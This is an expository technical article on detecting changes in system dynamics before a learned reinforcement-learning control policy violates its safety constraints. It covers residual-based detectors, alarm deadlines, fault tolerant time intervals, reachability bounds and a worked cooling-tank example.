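# Detecting a change in dynamics before a learned policy violates its constraints

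## Learned policies, changing dynamics and what a drift detector has to do

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to control something such as a robot, a car or a cooling plant. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes in the current situation and returns an action. Engineers usually train and check the policy in a simulator or on a test rig, then run it on equipment that wears, clogs and is exposed to bad weather. Drift detection means watching the running equipment for signs that it has stopped responding to actions the way it did in training. When a wrong response can cause harm, the signs have to appear early enough for a backup to take over.

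The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At every step the system is in some state s, which describes it completely enough that earlier history adds no information about what comes next. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in that state. The system then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The function P is called the transition kernel, or the dynamics.

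The kernel P is a property of the equipment and its surroundings, while the policy π is a property of the controller, so a worn brake pad changes P and retraining changes π. The surroundings include other people. If drivers in a city start to brake later, P has changed for every self-driving car there. The nominal kernel is the one that held while engineers trained or verified the policy. Drift is any later change from the nominal kernel, sudden or slow, and the change point is the moment when that change begins, which the operator doesn't know.

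### Two kinds of constraint, and the kernel behind both

A safety constraint can ban certain states outright. *SafeAdapt* (2026) divides states into safe and unsafe, and counts a policy as safe if it never enters an unsafe one. Such a guarantee is rarely possible in a system with randomness, so *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps at a small value δ.

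The alternative is a budget. Each step carries a cost, and the expected total over n steps must stay within a limit d:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. Such a budget is usually used up over many steps, whereas one bad step violates a ban. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tracks the remaining budget, which is the total budget d minus the costs so far, and the operator can monitor it. A budget that holds in expectation can still be exceeded in single runs.

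Whichever form the constraint takes, the proof that a policy satisfies it depends on the transition kernel P. Suppose that under the nominal kernel the policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of entering a forbidden state at each step. Over 1,000 steps the chance is just under 1%, which meets a cap of 1%. If wear raises the chance per step to 1 in 1,000, the same policy enters a forbidden state in about 63% of runs. The proof is still valid, but it assumed the nominal kernel, which no longer describes the system. A guarantee based on testing has the same weakness, because every test run was sampled from the nominal kernel.

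Constrained reinforcement learning often assumes a fixed environment (*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, 2025). When the environment changes, a fixed constraint can become unsafe or needlessly strict (Tomashevskiy, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Robust methods loosen the assumption without removing it. *Fuz-RL* (2026), for instance, requires the constraint to hold for every kernel within a distance ε of the nominal one. A policy that meets this requirement can tolerate drift within that distance, but the guarantee doesn't cover kernels farther away.

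A very small change in dynamics can make a policy fail, but how much change it takes has to be tested. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, trained an agent for emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. Every 0.1 seconds the agent read the car's speed and the distance to an obstacle ahead, then braked or accelerated. When they made the car accelerate 10% harder than in training, the agent sometimes hit the obstacle.

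Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, saw similar fragility in a simulated moon lander. When they changed gravity from its nominal 9.8 to values between 9 and 10, the policy's average reward fell from 213.5 to 100.5. Reward is a looser measure than a crash count, and they deliberately chose changes mild enough not to wreck the lander at once. Still, a small change in gravity cut the reward by more than half, which is a reason to be wary of trusting a learned policy outside its training conditions.

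### What counts as a change in dynamics

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break a single step of interaction into five factors:

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

From left to right, these describe the starting state, the observation o that the sensors return, the action, the next state and the reward r. Drift is a change in p(s′ | s, a) only. Whether a stuck valve counts as drift depends on how a is defined. If a is the action that the equipment carried out, p(s′ | s, a) is unchanged. But monitors normally record the action that the policy commanded, and the same command now leads to different next states, so the fault counts as drift.

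Unusual states are what a detector is most likely to mistake for a change in dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues describe obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The scene changes at every step, but the dynamics stay the same. They would change if the obstacles began to move two cells per step. Similarly, a policy driving a car with sound tyres may handle an unfamiliar mountain road badly, which is a real hazard, but the dynamics have not changed because the tyres grip as they always did.

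Conversely, each state can look ordinary on its own while the transitions between states are abnormal. A score that flags unfamiliar states can therefore react to the mountain road and miss the worn tyres. In practice, the two problems often occur together. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a policy's actions help to produce its future inputs, so drift can carry the system into states that training never covered.

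Sensor faults change p(o | s) without changing the physical system. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls these sensory anomalies, and calls changes in the transition function semantic anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates the first with a car that was trained by day and now drives at night, and the second with a car whose tyres have a new coefficient of friction.

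The distinction between a change in dynamics and a perception error is clear in theory but hard to draw from data. In a second experiment, Gardille and Ahmad kept the car's mechanics the same and changed the weather to heavy rain at sunset. The image network then overestimated the distance to the obstacle, and the same statistical test that had detected the stronger acceleration detected this error too. An alarm from that test means that prediction and observation disagree, but it does not identify the cause. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying the changed factor from observed data to future research. The cause matters when choosing a fallback, because one that reads the same faulty sensor may be no safer than the policy it replaces.

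Two changes can hide each other in the observations. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its true side through a camera. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera reverses the image. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases. The fault becomes visible only when the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way. For much the same reason, a monitor for dynamics needs the actions as well as the observations.

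Changes in the reward are easier to ignore. If the operator starts to value speed over fuel, a policy with fixed parameters and the equipment it controls both behave as before. But a change in the safety cost can push the expected total cost over budget even if P stays the same. A detector that compares predicted and observed states cannot detect this, so the costs need a separate check.

### Sudden, gradual and temporary drift

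The simplest way for dynamics to change is an abrupt switch. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) models this as one kernel up to a given time, another from then until the next switch, and so on. A snapped belt or a new payload causes this kind of change. Dynamics can also drift gradually. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models this with a hidden parameter that moves a little at each step and shifts the dynamics with it. If the parameter follows a noisy sine wave, for example, old dynamics return as the wave repeats.

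*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) distinguishes such recurring conditions from one-way degradation, which only a repair reverses. Temporary drift, such as a gust of wind or an actuator that sticks now and then, may end before a detector has enough evidence to react, and the constraint violation may be over by then too.

A gradual change in dynamics can be harder to detect than a sudden one. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated lander. In one test, they multiplied every movement of the lander by a constant factor from a set moment on. In another, they raised the factor to a similar level over 200 steps. The best detector ranked a reading taken after the change above a fault-free reading about 93% of the time for the sudden change and about 87% for the ramp. Early in a ramp, the dynamics are almost nominal, so there is little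 to detect and often little danger. The start of a gradual drift is therefore a poor marker of when the danger begins.

### Model, residual, alarm, fallback

Most of these detectors work the same way. A model of the nominal dynamics, fit to data from normal operation, predicts the next observation from the current state and action. The residual is the difference between that prediction and the next sensor reading. Gardille and Ahmad treat the residual under nominal dynamics as random noise around zero, and expect a change in the dynamics to shift its average. A decision rule triggers an alarm based on the residuals. The classic rule is CUSUM, which compares a running sum to a threshold. The alarm triggers a fallback, either a simpler controller or a shutdown. For a self-driving car, Nasvytis and colleagues suggest parking at the side of the road.

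The loop can fail by raising the alarm too late or not at all. An alarm is too late if it misses the alarm deadline, the longest delay after the change point that still lets the fallback prevent the violation. Gardille and Ahmad consider their test significant once it has more than 50 samples, which at 0.1 seconds each takes about five seconds of driving. That may be quick enough to notice a slow loss of engine tuning, but a car at 50 km/h covers roughly 70 metres in five seconds, so the test is of little use for an obstacle 40 metres ahead.

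A detector can also fail by raising an alarm when nothing has changed. Each false alarm stops the plant or replaces a good controller with a crude one, and after enough of them operators will be tempted to switch the detector off. A more sensitive detector is less likely to miss a real change but raises more false alarms, because it reacts to weaker evidence, which ordinary noise produces all the time.

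A detector can more easily achieve a short delay if it is allowed more false alarms, and Danesh and Fern's results give an idea of this trade-off. For changes in dynamics, their detectors took on average between 5 and 7.5 time steps to raise an alarm, depending on the environment, but they also raised alarms at 10% to 18% of the time steps at which nothing was wrong. Danesh and Fern judged these false alarm rates too high for practical use and wanted them lower by orders of magnitude.

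### An invented example: the cooling tank

In a hypothetical plant, a learned policy cools a tank of liquid. Once a minute, the policy reads a thermometer and sets a valve that controls how much coolant flows through a heat exchanger. The constraint is that the tank must never reach its temperature limit. The tank is now 1 °C below that limit and stays there while the exchanger is clean.

A model predicts how much heat the exchanger should remove each minute at the current valve setting, and a heat meter measures how much it actually removes. The meter's errors are independent from one minute to the next, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model's prediction is exact as long as the exchanger is clean, so the residual (predicted heat minus measured heat) then also has mean zero and standard deviation σ.

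Then deposits foul the exchanger. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the loss happens all at once, at an unknown minute, and stays constant. The exchanger now removes σ less heat per minute than the model predicts, and the tank warms by 0.05 °C a minute. The thermometer shows only whole degrees, rounded down, so its reading does not change before the tank reaches the limit. Because the reading is steady, the policy does not adjust the valve.

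This leaves the heat meter as the only early sign, and it is a weak one. The residual now averages σ instead of zero, a shift only as large as the noise. If the meter's errors follow a bell curve, the residual exceeds σ about one minute in six when the exchanger is clean and only half the time when it is fouled. The detector therefore has to combine several readings, and the tank warms for another minute with each one. After the alarm, the fallback takes another 8 minutes, its reaction time, to stop the temperature rising.

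## How long a drift can run before the safety guarantee fails

At 0.05 °C a minute, the fouled cooling tank takes 20 minutes to warm by the 1 °C that separates it from its limit. The fallback needs 8 of those minutes, which leaves 12 for the detector. The general rule is

alarm deadline = time from the change point to the violation − reaction time

where the time to the violation is the time it would take if nobody intervened. An alarm after 15 minutes, for example, correctly reports a fault and comes before any violation. But the tank is then 5 minutes from its limit, and the fallback needs 8.

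The subtraction assumes the tank keeps warming at the full rate until the fallback stops it. In practice the warming would slow before stopping, so an alarm at exactly 12 minutes should still keep the tank just below the limit.

The detector has to raise the alarm within 12 minutes of the fouling, whenever that happens, so it has 12 heat-meter readings to work with. The operator can't use this deadline as a countdown, because they don't know when the fouling happened.

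### The fault tolerant time interval in car engineering

Car engineers do the same calculation under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The quantity is called the fault tolerant time interval, and the standard's 2018 edition defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event (as given in Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*).

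In *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), the fault detection time interval runs from the fault to its detection, and the fault reaction time interval runs from detection until the system is in a controlled state. The reaction has to succeed before the fault tolerant time interval ends. Lengare, Yadav and Shiraskar (2025), in *Automating Fault Detection Time Interval in Automotive Functional Safety Using HIL Simulation*, call detection and reaction together the fault handling time interval.

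In these terms, the tank has a fault tolerant time interval of 20 minutes and a reaction interval of 8, so its detection interval can last at most 12 minutes. The idea also applies outside cars. A Texas Instruments safety manual for a microcontroller likens the fault tolerant time interval to the "process safety time" in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems.

By definition, the interval is the shortest time in which a fault could cause harm. If a fault usually takes a minute to cause harm but can do so in two seconds when traffic is dense, the interval is two seconds.

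ISO 26262 asks engineers to identify the fault tolerant time interval and partition it, but Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019), in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development*, found very little guidance on how to do so. One difficulty is deciding when the interval ends. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues point out that engineers can record the time of a fault exactly but usually judge the onset of the hazard subjectively. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. The hazard begins when the score crosses a chosen threshold.

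An earlier method for trucks uses a distance instead. In *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Awowede and colleagues (2021) first limit how far a malfunction may move the truck, then calculate how long it takes to move that far. If the limit is half a metre and a stationary truck starts to accelerate by itself at 1 m/s², it reaches the limit in one second, so the electronics have one second to detect the fault and stop the truck.

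Wear and fouling can have any size, which makes the interval harder to fix than for a component that either works or fails. For the tank, suppose that the warming is proportional to the heat that the exchanger fails to remove, and that the fallback always takes 8 minutes:

| Heat not removed, per minute | Warming per minute | Time to the limit | Alarm deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.025 °C | 40 min | 32 min |
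| σ | 0.05 °C | 20 min | 12 min |
| 2σ | 0.1 °C | 10 min | 2 min |
| 2.5σ | 0.125 °C | 8 min | 0 min |
| 4σ | 0.2 °C | 5 min | −3 min |

Doubling the loss from σ to 2σ halves the time to the limit but cuts the deadline from 12 minutes to 2, because the reaction time stays the same. The larger loss is easier to distinguish from noise in each reading, but the detector gets only two readings before the deadline. A deadline is therefore hard to interpret without the drift size it was calculated for.

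### Why the point of no return sets the deadline

Twelve minutes after the fouling, the tank is 0.4 °C below its limit and will exceed it in another 8 minutes. The fallback needs all 8 minutes to prevent the violation, so minute 12 is the point of no return. An evaluation that counts every alarm before the violation as a success would credit a detector for alarms between minutes 12 and 20, which come too late to prevent it.

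Research on safe reinforcement learning has a related concept, the irrecoverable state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) defines it as a state that is not itself a violation but leads to one whatever the agent does. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) adds a time limit by defining a state as k-irrecoverable if the system is certain to become unsafe within k steps under any control. Its example is a car travelling fast on a low-friction surface.

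Both definitions assume the best possible controller, but a real plant has only the fallback installed in it. The definition for an actual fallback comes from the simplex architecture, which switches between a high-performance controller that nobody can verify and a simpler, verified one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

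*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of states as recoverable if the simple fallback controller, starting anywhere in the set, keeps the system inside it. The point of no return lies on the edge of this set. Since a digital controller acts only once per time step, it should switch slightly before the edge. A common margin is the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a step. For the tank, this margin is 0.05 °C, so the fallback should take over no later than 0.45 °C below the limit.

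*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) observes that a safe switching rule depends on an accurate description of the fallback's recoverable region. Drift can make that description wrong. For example, a car might be travelling at 72 km/h with an obstacle 60 metres ahead and hard braking as its fallback. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the car stops in about 25 metres and can wait another 1.7 seconds before braking. On snow with a coefficient of 0.3, it needs about 68 metres and can no longer stop in time, but a switching rule verified on dry roads would still let it drive on.

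For the same reason, engineers have to measure the tank's 8-minute reaction time with the exchanger fouled. If the fallback pushes more coolant through the same exchanger, it may need 15 minutes, which would cut the deadline to 5 minutes. If the exchanger can no longer remove enough heat even at full flow, there is no deadline a detector could meet.

The deadline also depends on the system's state when the change happens. At 36 km/h the car on snow stops in 17 metres, which leaves 4.3 seconds for detection. A tank that starts 2 °C below its limit has 32 minutes for detection instead of 12.

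The state that determines the tank's point of no return includes both the temperature and the condition of the exchanger, which no sensor measures directly. Suppose the fouling builds up gradually, so the warming rate starts at zero and grows by 0.005 °C per minute every minute. The tank again reaches its limit after 20 minutes, and the alarm deadline is again minute 12. But at minute 12 the tank is still 0.64 °C below the limit, because most of the warming is yet to come. A rule that switches at 0.4 °C below the limit, which is right for sudden fouling, would switch about three and a half minutes too late.

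### Estimating the deadline by reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates every state that a system could get to within a given time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use it to calculate a deadline while the system runs. Their subject is sensor attacks, in which someone falsifies readings so that the controller steers the system into danger. They model the system as

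xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + vₜ

Here x is the state, u the control command and v a disturbance of limited size, and the matrices A and B describe the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues start from the latest state estimate they still trust. For each following step, they calculate a box containing every state the system could reach at that step, allowing any command within the actuators' range. The deadline is the last step before the box first touches the unsafe region.

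The box is larger than the set of states the system can reach, so the estimated deadline tends to be early. For drift it may be much too early, because an attacked controller might issue any command, whereas a learned policy under drift still chooses its own actions. If the calculation allowed every valve setting for the tank, including fully closed, it would predict a violation much sooner than 20 minutes.

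Zhang and colleagues do not subtract the reaction time. For the tank, with the policy's valve setting held fixed, their deadline would be about 20 minutes, which is too late for the fallback to help. Xu, Chen and colleagues make this criticism in *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They call a state recoverable if some sequence of commands leads from it to a target region without leaving the safe region. At run time they count how many consecutive future steps stay recoverable and call this number the recoverable time window. It corresponds to the alarm deadline and shrinks as the system approaches danger.

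Both methods keep A and B fixed, which is reasonable when an attacker falsifies readings without changing the machinery. Drift changes A and B, so the calculation needs a limit on how much they can change.

El-Kebir, Pirosmanishvili and Ornik (2022), in *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics*, start from such a limit. They calculate the nominal system's reachable set in advance, when there is plenty of time to compute it. After a fault, they can inflate this set to contain everything the damaged system might reach, which shows whether the system could enter a forbidden state. They can also shrink it to states the damaged system can certainly still reach, which shows whether a fallback with weakened actuators can still get to safety.

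The amount of inflation comes from a bound on how fast the damaged system departs from the nominal one. In a simple case the actuators keep their full range, the rates of change differ by at most γ, and an existing deviation grows at a rate of at most L times its size. Then

deviation after time t ≤ (γ / L) · (e^(Lt) − 1)

and when L is zero the bound is γt. The tank has γ = 0.05 °C per minute and L = 0, which gives back the 20 minutes to the limit.

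If the liquid reacts chemically and gives off more heat as it warms, with L = 0.1 per minute, the deviation could reach 1 °C after only 11 minutes, and the alarm deadline falls from 12 minutes to 3. Starting 2 °C below the limit instead of 1 °C would add only about 5 minutes, compared with 20 in the original tank.

### Estimating the deadline by simulation

Where the equations are too complicated for reachability analysis, engineers can simulate the worst drift they intend to cover. They introduce the drift, leave the learned policy in control for k more steps, then hand over to the fallback and see whether the system violates its constraint. They repeat this with larger k. The largest k without a violation is the alarm deadline for that drift and starting state. If the system has randomness, each k needs many runs, and someone has to decide what share of failures is acceptable.

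How long a drift can run depends as much on the starting state as on the drift itself. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues measure the time from an injected fault to the hazard threshold and keep the shortest time for each hazard. For a learned policy, the equivalent is to start runs from many of the states it visits in operation and keep the shortest deadline. A detector with one fixed setting has to meet that deadline, although it would have longer in most states.

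Reachability analysis often gives a deadline that is too short because it covers every drift within the assumed limit, including combinations of unfavorable conditions that never occur. Simulation can give a deadline that is too long because it covers only the drifts and states tested. Neither method protects against a drift larger than assumed.

### When no detector is fast enough

In the tank, a loss of 2.5σ or more leaves a deadline of zero or less. Even a detector that raised the alarm in the same minute would be too late, because the fallback alone takes all the available time. The remaining options are to give the system more margin or to use a policy that tolerates the change.

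Running the tank at a lower temperature gives it more margin, and a faster fallback uses less of that margin. The same equation gives the margin needed. At a loss of 4σ, the tank warms by 0.2 °C a minute, so if detection takes 5 minutes and the reaction another 8, the tank has to start 2.6 °C below its limit.

In *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022) start from known delays and derive the margin that a system needs. In one design they analyse, a hacked controller crashes within two control periods and a backup restores it within another two, so the physical system has to stay safe through four periods of bad control.

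Al Maruf and colleagues also require a minimum stretch of normal operation before the next attack. Recovering from a drift also uses up margin. If the fallback leaves the tank 0.4 °C below its limit and the learned policy takes over again, another loss of σ would bring the tank to its limit in 8 minutes, so the deadline is zero until the tank cools.

The system can also avoid places where the fallback wouldn't work. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) simulates a drone that lands as a fallback if its camera-based positioning fails. To reach its goal, the drone must cross a busy road, where landing is dangerous. The controller always keeps a safe landing plan available, so the drone slows down before the road and crosses only once it has found a plan to land on the far side. When the controller instead looked for a landing plan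 only after the fault, the drone had to land on the road.

A robust policy does not need an alarm for drift within the range its guarantee covers. But drifts that cannot be detected in time tend to be large and fall outside that range, so a safety margin is usually more realistic.

### What a late alarm does to the guarantee

Suppose that the constraint is a ban on certain states and that drift occurs at some point in the run. A violation before the change point falls under the original guarantee. If the violation comes later, either the alarm missed its deadline or it was in time and the fallback failed. No other case is possible, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Hence

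P(violation) ≤ P(violation before the change) + P(missed deadline) + P(fallback fails after a timely alarm)

The bound doesn't require the events to be independent, but its first probability must include violations the fallback causes when a false alarm makes it take over a healthy system.

Suppose the probability of a violation before the change is 0.1%, and the fallback fails after a timely alarm with probability 0.5%. The bound on the total violation probability is the sum of these two and the probability that the detector misses its deadline. If the detector misses its deadline 1% of the time, the bound is 1.6%. If it misses half the time, the bound is 50.6%, even though the policy and the fallback are the same. To keep the bound at or below 1%, the detector may miss its deadline at most 0.4% of the time.

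The true risk can be lower than the bound, because a missed deadline does not always lead to a violation. The drift may be temporary, or the system may move away from danger. In the tank with constant fouling, however, the system reaches the limit after nearly every missed deadline.

All these figures are for runs in which drift occurs. If only one run in a hundred has any drift, and the 0.1% applies to the others as well, the overall bound with a detector that misses half its deadlines is about 0.6%. This much lower bound depends on knowing how often drift occurs, and it doesn't apply to a plant that is already fouled, for which the earlier figures still hold.

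The chance of a missed deadline depends on the alarm threshold. For attacks on industrial control systems, *OT-DETECT* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound on that chance.

Sinha and colleagues prove a guarantee of a similar form for perception faults. They calibrate their alarm on N recorded faults, with a chosen risk tolerance δ, and show that the system stays safe with probability at least

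1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − shift

With δ at 2% and 99 recorded faults, this comes to 97% minus the shift. The bound has no term for a failed fallback, because their controller keeps a workable fallback plan at every step and they assume that disturbances stay within known limits. But the bound requires the alarm to sound by the first step at which the perception error is too large, so it doesn't allow the fault to go undetected for even one step.

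The shift term measures how much the faults that occur in operation differ from the recorded ones. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. A drift detector has the same problem, because engineers measure its rate of missed deadlines on drifts they chose to simulate, and the rate may be higher for the drift that occurs in operation.

### Cost budgets

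With a cost budget, a late alarm does its damage gradually. Take a budget of 10 units over 1,000 steps and a policy that costs 0.008 units per step under nominal dynamics. The expected total is 8, which leaves 2 units of slack. Drift raises the cost to 0.05 per step. Each step under drift then uses up 0.042 units of slack, and the slack lasts

2 / (0.05 − 0.008) ≈ 48 steps

If the fallback takes 8 steps to bring the cost back down, about 40 are left for detection.

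Missing this deadline slightly does little harm. If the system spends 60 steps at the higher cost, the expected total is about 10.5 units, or 5% over budget. After 100 steps it is 12.2. In the tank, by contrast, a minute's delay near the deadline determines whether the constraint is violated.

The 48-step limit holds only if the fallback's cost per step is no higher than the policy's was before the drift. Suppose the change comes at step 500, when the policy has used 4 units of the budget, and the fallback takes effect as soon as the alarm is raised. If the fallback is a shutdown with zero cost, detection can use all 6 remaining units, which last 120 steps at the higher cost. A fallback with a cost of 0.01 per step for the rest of the run leaves only 25 steps for detection. At 0.02 per step, the fallback alone would need 10 units for the remaining 500 steps, so the run would exceed its budget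 even with an immediate alarm.

For a budget on the expected cost, the relevant measure of the detector is its average delay, rather than how often the delay exceeds the deadline, which is the measure for a ban. Suppose half of all alarms take effect after 10 steps and half after 80. The average delay is 45 steps, which uses 1.9 units of slack and keeps the expected total within budget, even though half the runs missed the 48-step deadline. An operator who needs nearly every run to stay within budget still has to count missed deadlines.

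### A bound from the size of the change alone

Sometimes engineers can limit how much the kernel has changed but cannot say which states it will lead to. They can still bound the added risk by using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the next-state distributions of the old and the new kernel when the policy chooses the actions. If the drift runs for D steps before the fallback takes over, then

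increase in the probability of a violation during those steps ≤ D · ε

We can see why by comparing two copies of the system that start in the same state, one under the old kernel and one under the new. While they are in the same state, we can link their random outcomes so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as the copies stay together, either both violate the constraint or neither does. The probability that they separate within D steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^D, which is never more than Dε.

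*On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) proves both the sum form of the bound and the sharper product form, but its norm is twice the distance used here. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) uses a related bound in safe reinforcement learning to account for errors in a learned dynamics model.

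In the earlier example of wear, the chance of entering a forbidden state rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per step. If nothing else changed, ε is 0.00099. A delay of 12 steps adds at most 1.2 percentage points to the risk, and a delay of 100 steps adds at most 9.9 points. After 1,000 steps, the simple bound on the increase is 99 points, while the product form gives about 63, close to the true increase of 62.

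The simple bound gives no information once Dε reaches 1, here after about 1,010 steps, because no probability can rise by more than 1. If the operator can accept only one extra percentage point of risk, the bound supports a delay of only about 10 steps.

If the drift never triggers an alarm, even a tiny ε does not guarantee safety in the long run. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (2016) shows this with two processes that behave like a fair coin and a slightly biased one. They are almost indistinguishable over a few tosses, but the share of heads converges to a different value for each. Over unlimited time, the total variation distance between them is therefore 1, however small the bias.

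The bound can also be vacuous from the start. A clean exchanger keeps the tank's temperature constant, and a fouled one raises it by exactly 0.05 °C in the next minute. The two next states always differ, so ε is 1 after a single step, even though the tank needs 20 minutes to reach its limit. Total variation distance doesn't measure how far apart the states are, so it suits changes in the probability of rare jumps much better than slow, predictable movement towards a limit.

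The same inequality limits detectors, because an alarm is also an event. Suppose a detector raises an alarm within D steps in 99% of runs with drift and in 1% of runs without. These probabilities differ by 98 percentage points, so Dε must be at least 0.98 if ε covers everything the detector observes. The simple bound on the added risk then rules out almost nothing. When the delay is long enough for such a detector to be reliable, the guarantee therefore has to come from the alarm deadline and a fallback that works.

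## Choosing the signal to monitor

The monitored signal has to react to a change in the dynamics before that change does harm, and as little as possible to anything else. In the cooling tank, a detector that used the thermometer would always miss the 12-minute deadline, however good its alarm rule, whereas the heat meter's residual starts to shift within a minute of the fouling.

### From a prediction to a residual

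To build a residual, engineers let the policy run under nominal dynamics and record each state, the action the policy commanded and the next state. They then fit a model f, often a small neural network, that predicts the change in state from the current state and action. The residual is the predicted change minus the observed one:

eₜ = f(sₜ, aₜ) − (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ)

Predicting the change in state works better than predicting the next state. A car's state changes little in 0.1 seconds, so a model that repeated the current state would look accurate even if it had learned nothing about the brakes.

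Most systems have several state components, in different units and with different amounts of noise. An error of 0.5 may be normal for a position in centimetres and alarming for an angle in radians. The residual therefore needs scaling by its covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each component's residual and shows how strongly each pair varies together. Engineers should estimate Σ on nominal data that they did not use to fit the model, since a model's errors on its own training data are too small. The scaled size of the residual is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

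D² = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

For a single component, D² is (e/σ)², the square of the residual measured in standard deviations. With several components, D² also depends on the correlations between their residuals. Suppose that gusts push a drone's sideways position and sideways speed off their predictions in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.9. If both residuals are one standard deviation too high, D² is about 1, which is consistent with an ordinary gust. If the position is one standard deviation too high and the speed is one too low, D² is 20. Checking each component separately would treat the two cases the same.

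If the residuals follow a bell curve around zero, D² also gives the log-likelihood of the observed transition, a measure of how well it fits the nominal dynamics:

log q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = −½ (D² + log det Σ + d log 2π)

Here d is the number of components. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) builds its score from likelihoods of this kind. If Σ is constant, so are the last two terms, and the likelihood ranks transitions exactly as D² does.

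The noise often depends on the situation. A walking robot is harder to predict when a foot hits the ground than in mid-stride, so the same residual can be ordinary in one phase and suspicious in the other. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, train networks that predict both a mean μ and a variance σ² for each component of the next state. For one component, the networks minimise

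−log p = ½ log σ²(s, a) + (s′ − μ(s, a))² / 2σ²(s, a) + constant

The first term keeps the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere, which would make any error look small.

D² ignores the direction of the error, which is a disadvantage when only one direction is dangerous. In the tank, fouling by σ shifts the average residual by one standard deviation of its noise, but shifts the average squared residual by only about 0.7 of the squared residual's standard deviation. If engineers know which way a dangerous drift would push the residual, they should keep the sign. D² is the better choice when the drift could go in any direction.

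### How well a signal separates drift from normal operation

Researchers usually rate a signal by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of readings under drift that exceed it against the share of fault-free readings that do. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random reading under drift is higher than a random fault-free one. A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

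A single heat-meter residual from the fouled tank has an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging 12 residuals, all from after the fouling, raises the AUROC to 0.99 because it cancels much of the noise.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient but also easy to overrate. If only one fault-free residual in 1,000 may exceed the tank's threshold, the threshold is about 3.1σ, and fewer than 2% of the fouled residuals exceed it, even though the AUROC is 0.76. AUROC also doesn't measure how long the signal takes to rise after the change point, so that delay, in steps, has to be reported with it.

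### Why the model needs the action

A model that predicts a car's next speed from its current speed alone can miss worn brakes. At 50 km/h, the policy might command the car to keep its speed or brake hard, so the model has to allow for both. If worn brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² instead of 8, the next speed falls between those two outcomes and looks ordinary. A model that also receives the command for full braking predicts a loss of 0.8 m/s over the next 0.1 seconds. The measured loss is 0.5 m/s, which leaves a clear residual of 0.3 m/s.

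Including the action in the monitored signal matters most when the policy compensates well for disturbances. In Haider and colleagues' version of Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, even severe disturbances reduced the policy's reward by only 2%. The cart and pole stayed in familiar positions, so a score based only on state familiarity did worse than chance at detecting the disturbances. A model that predicted the effect of each action reached an AUROC of 0.96.

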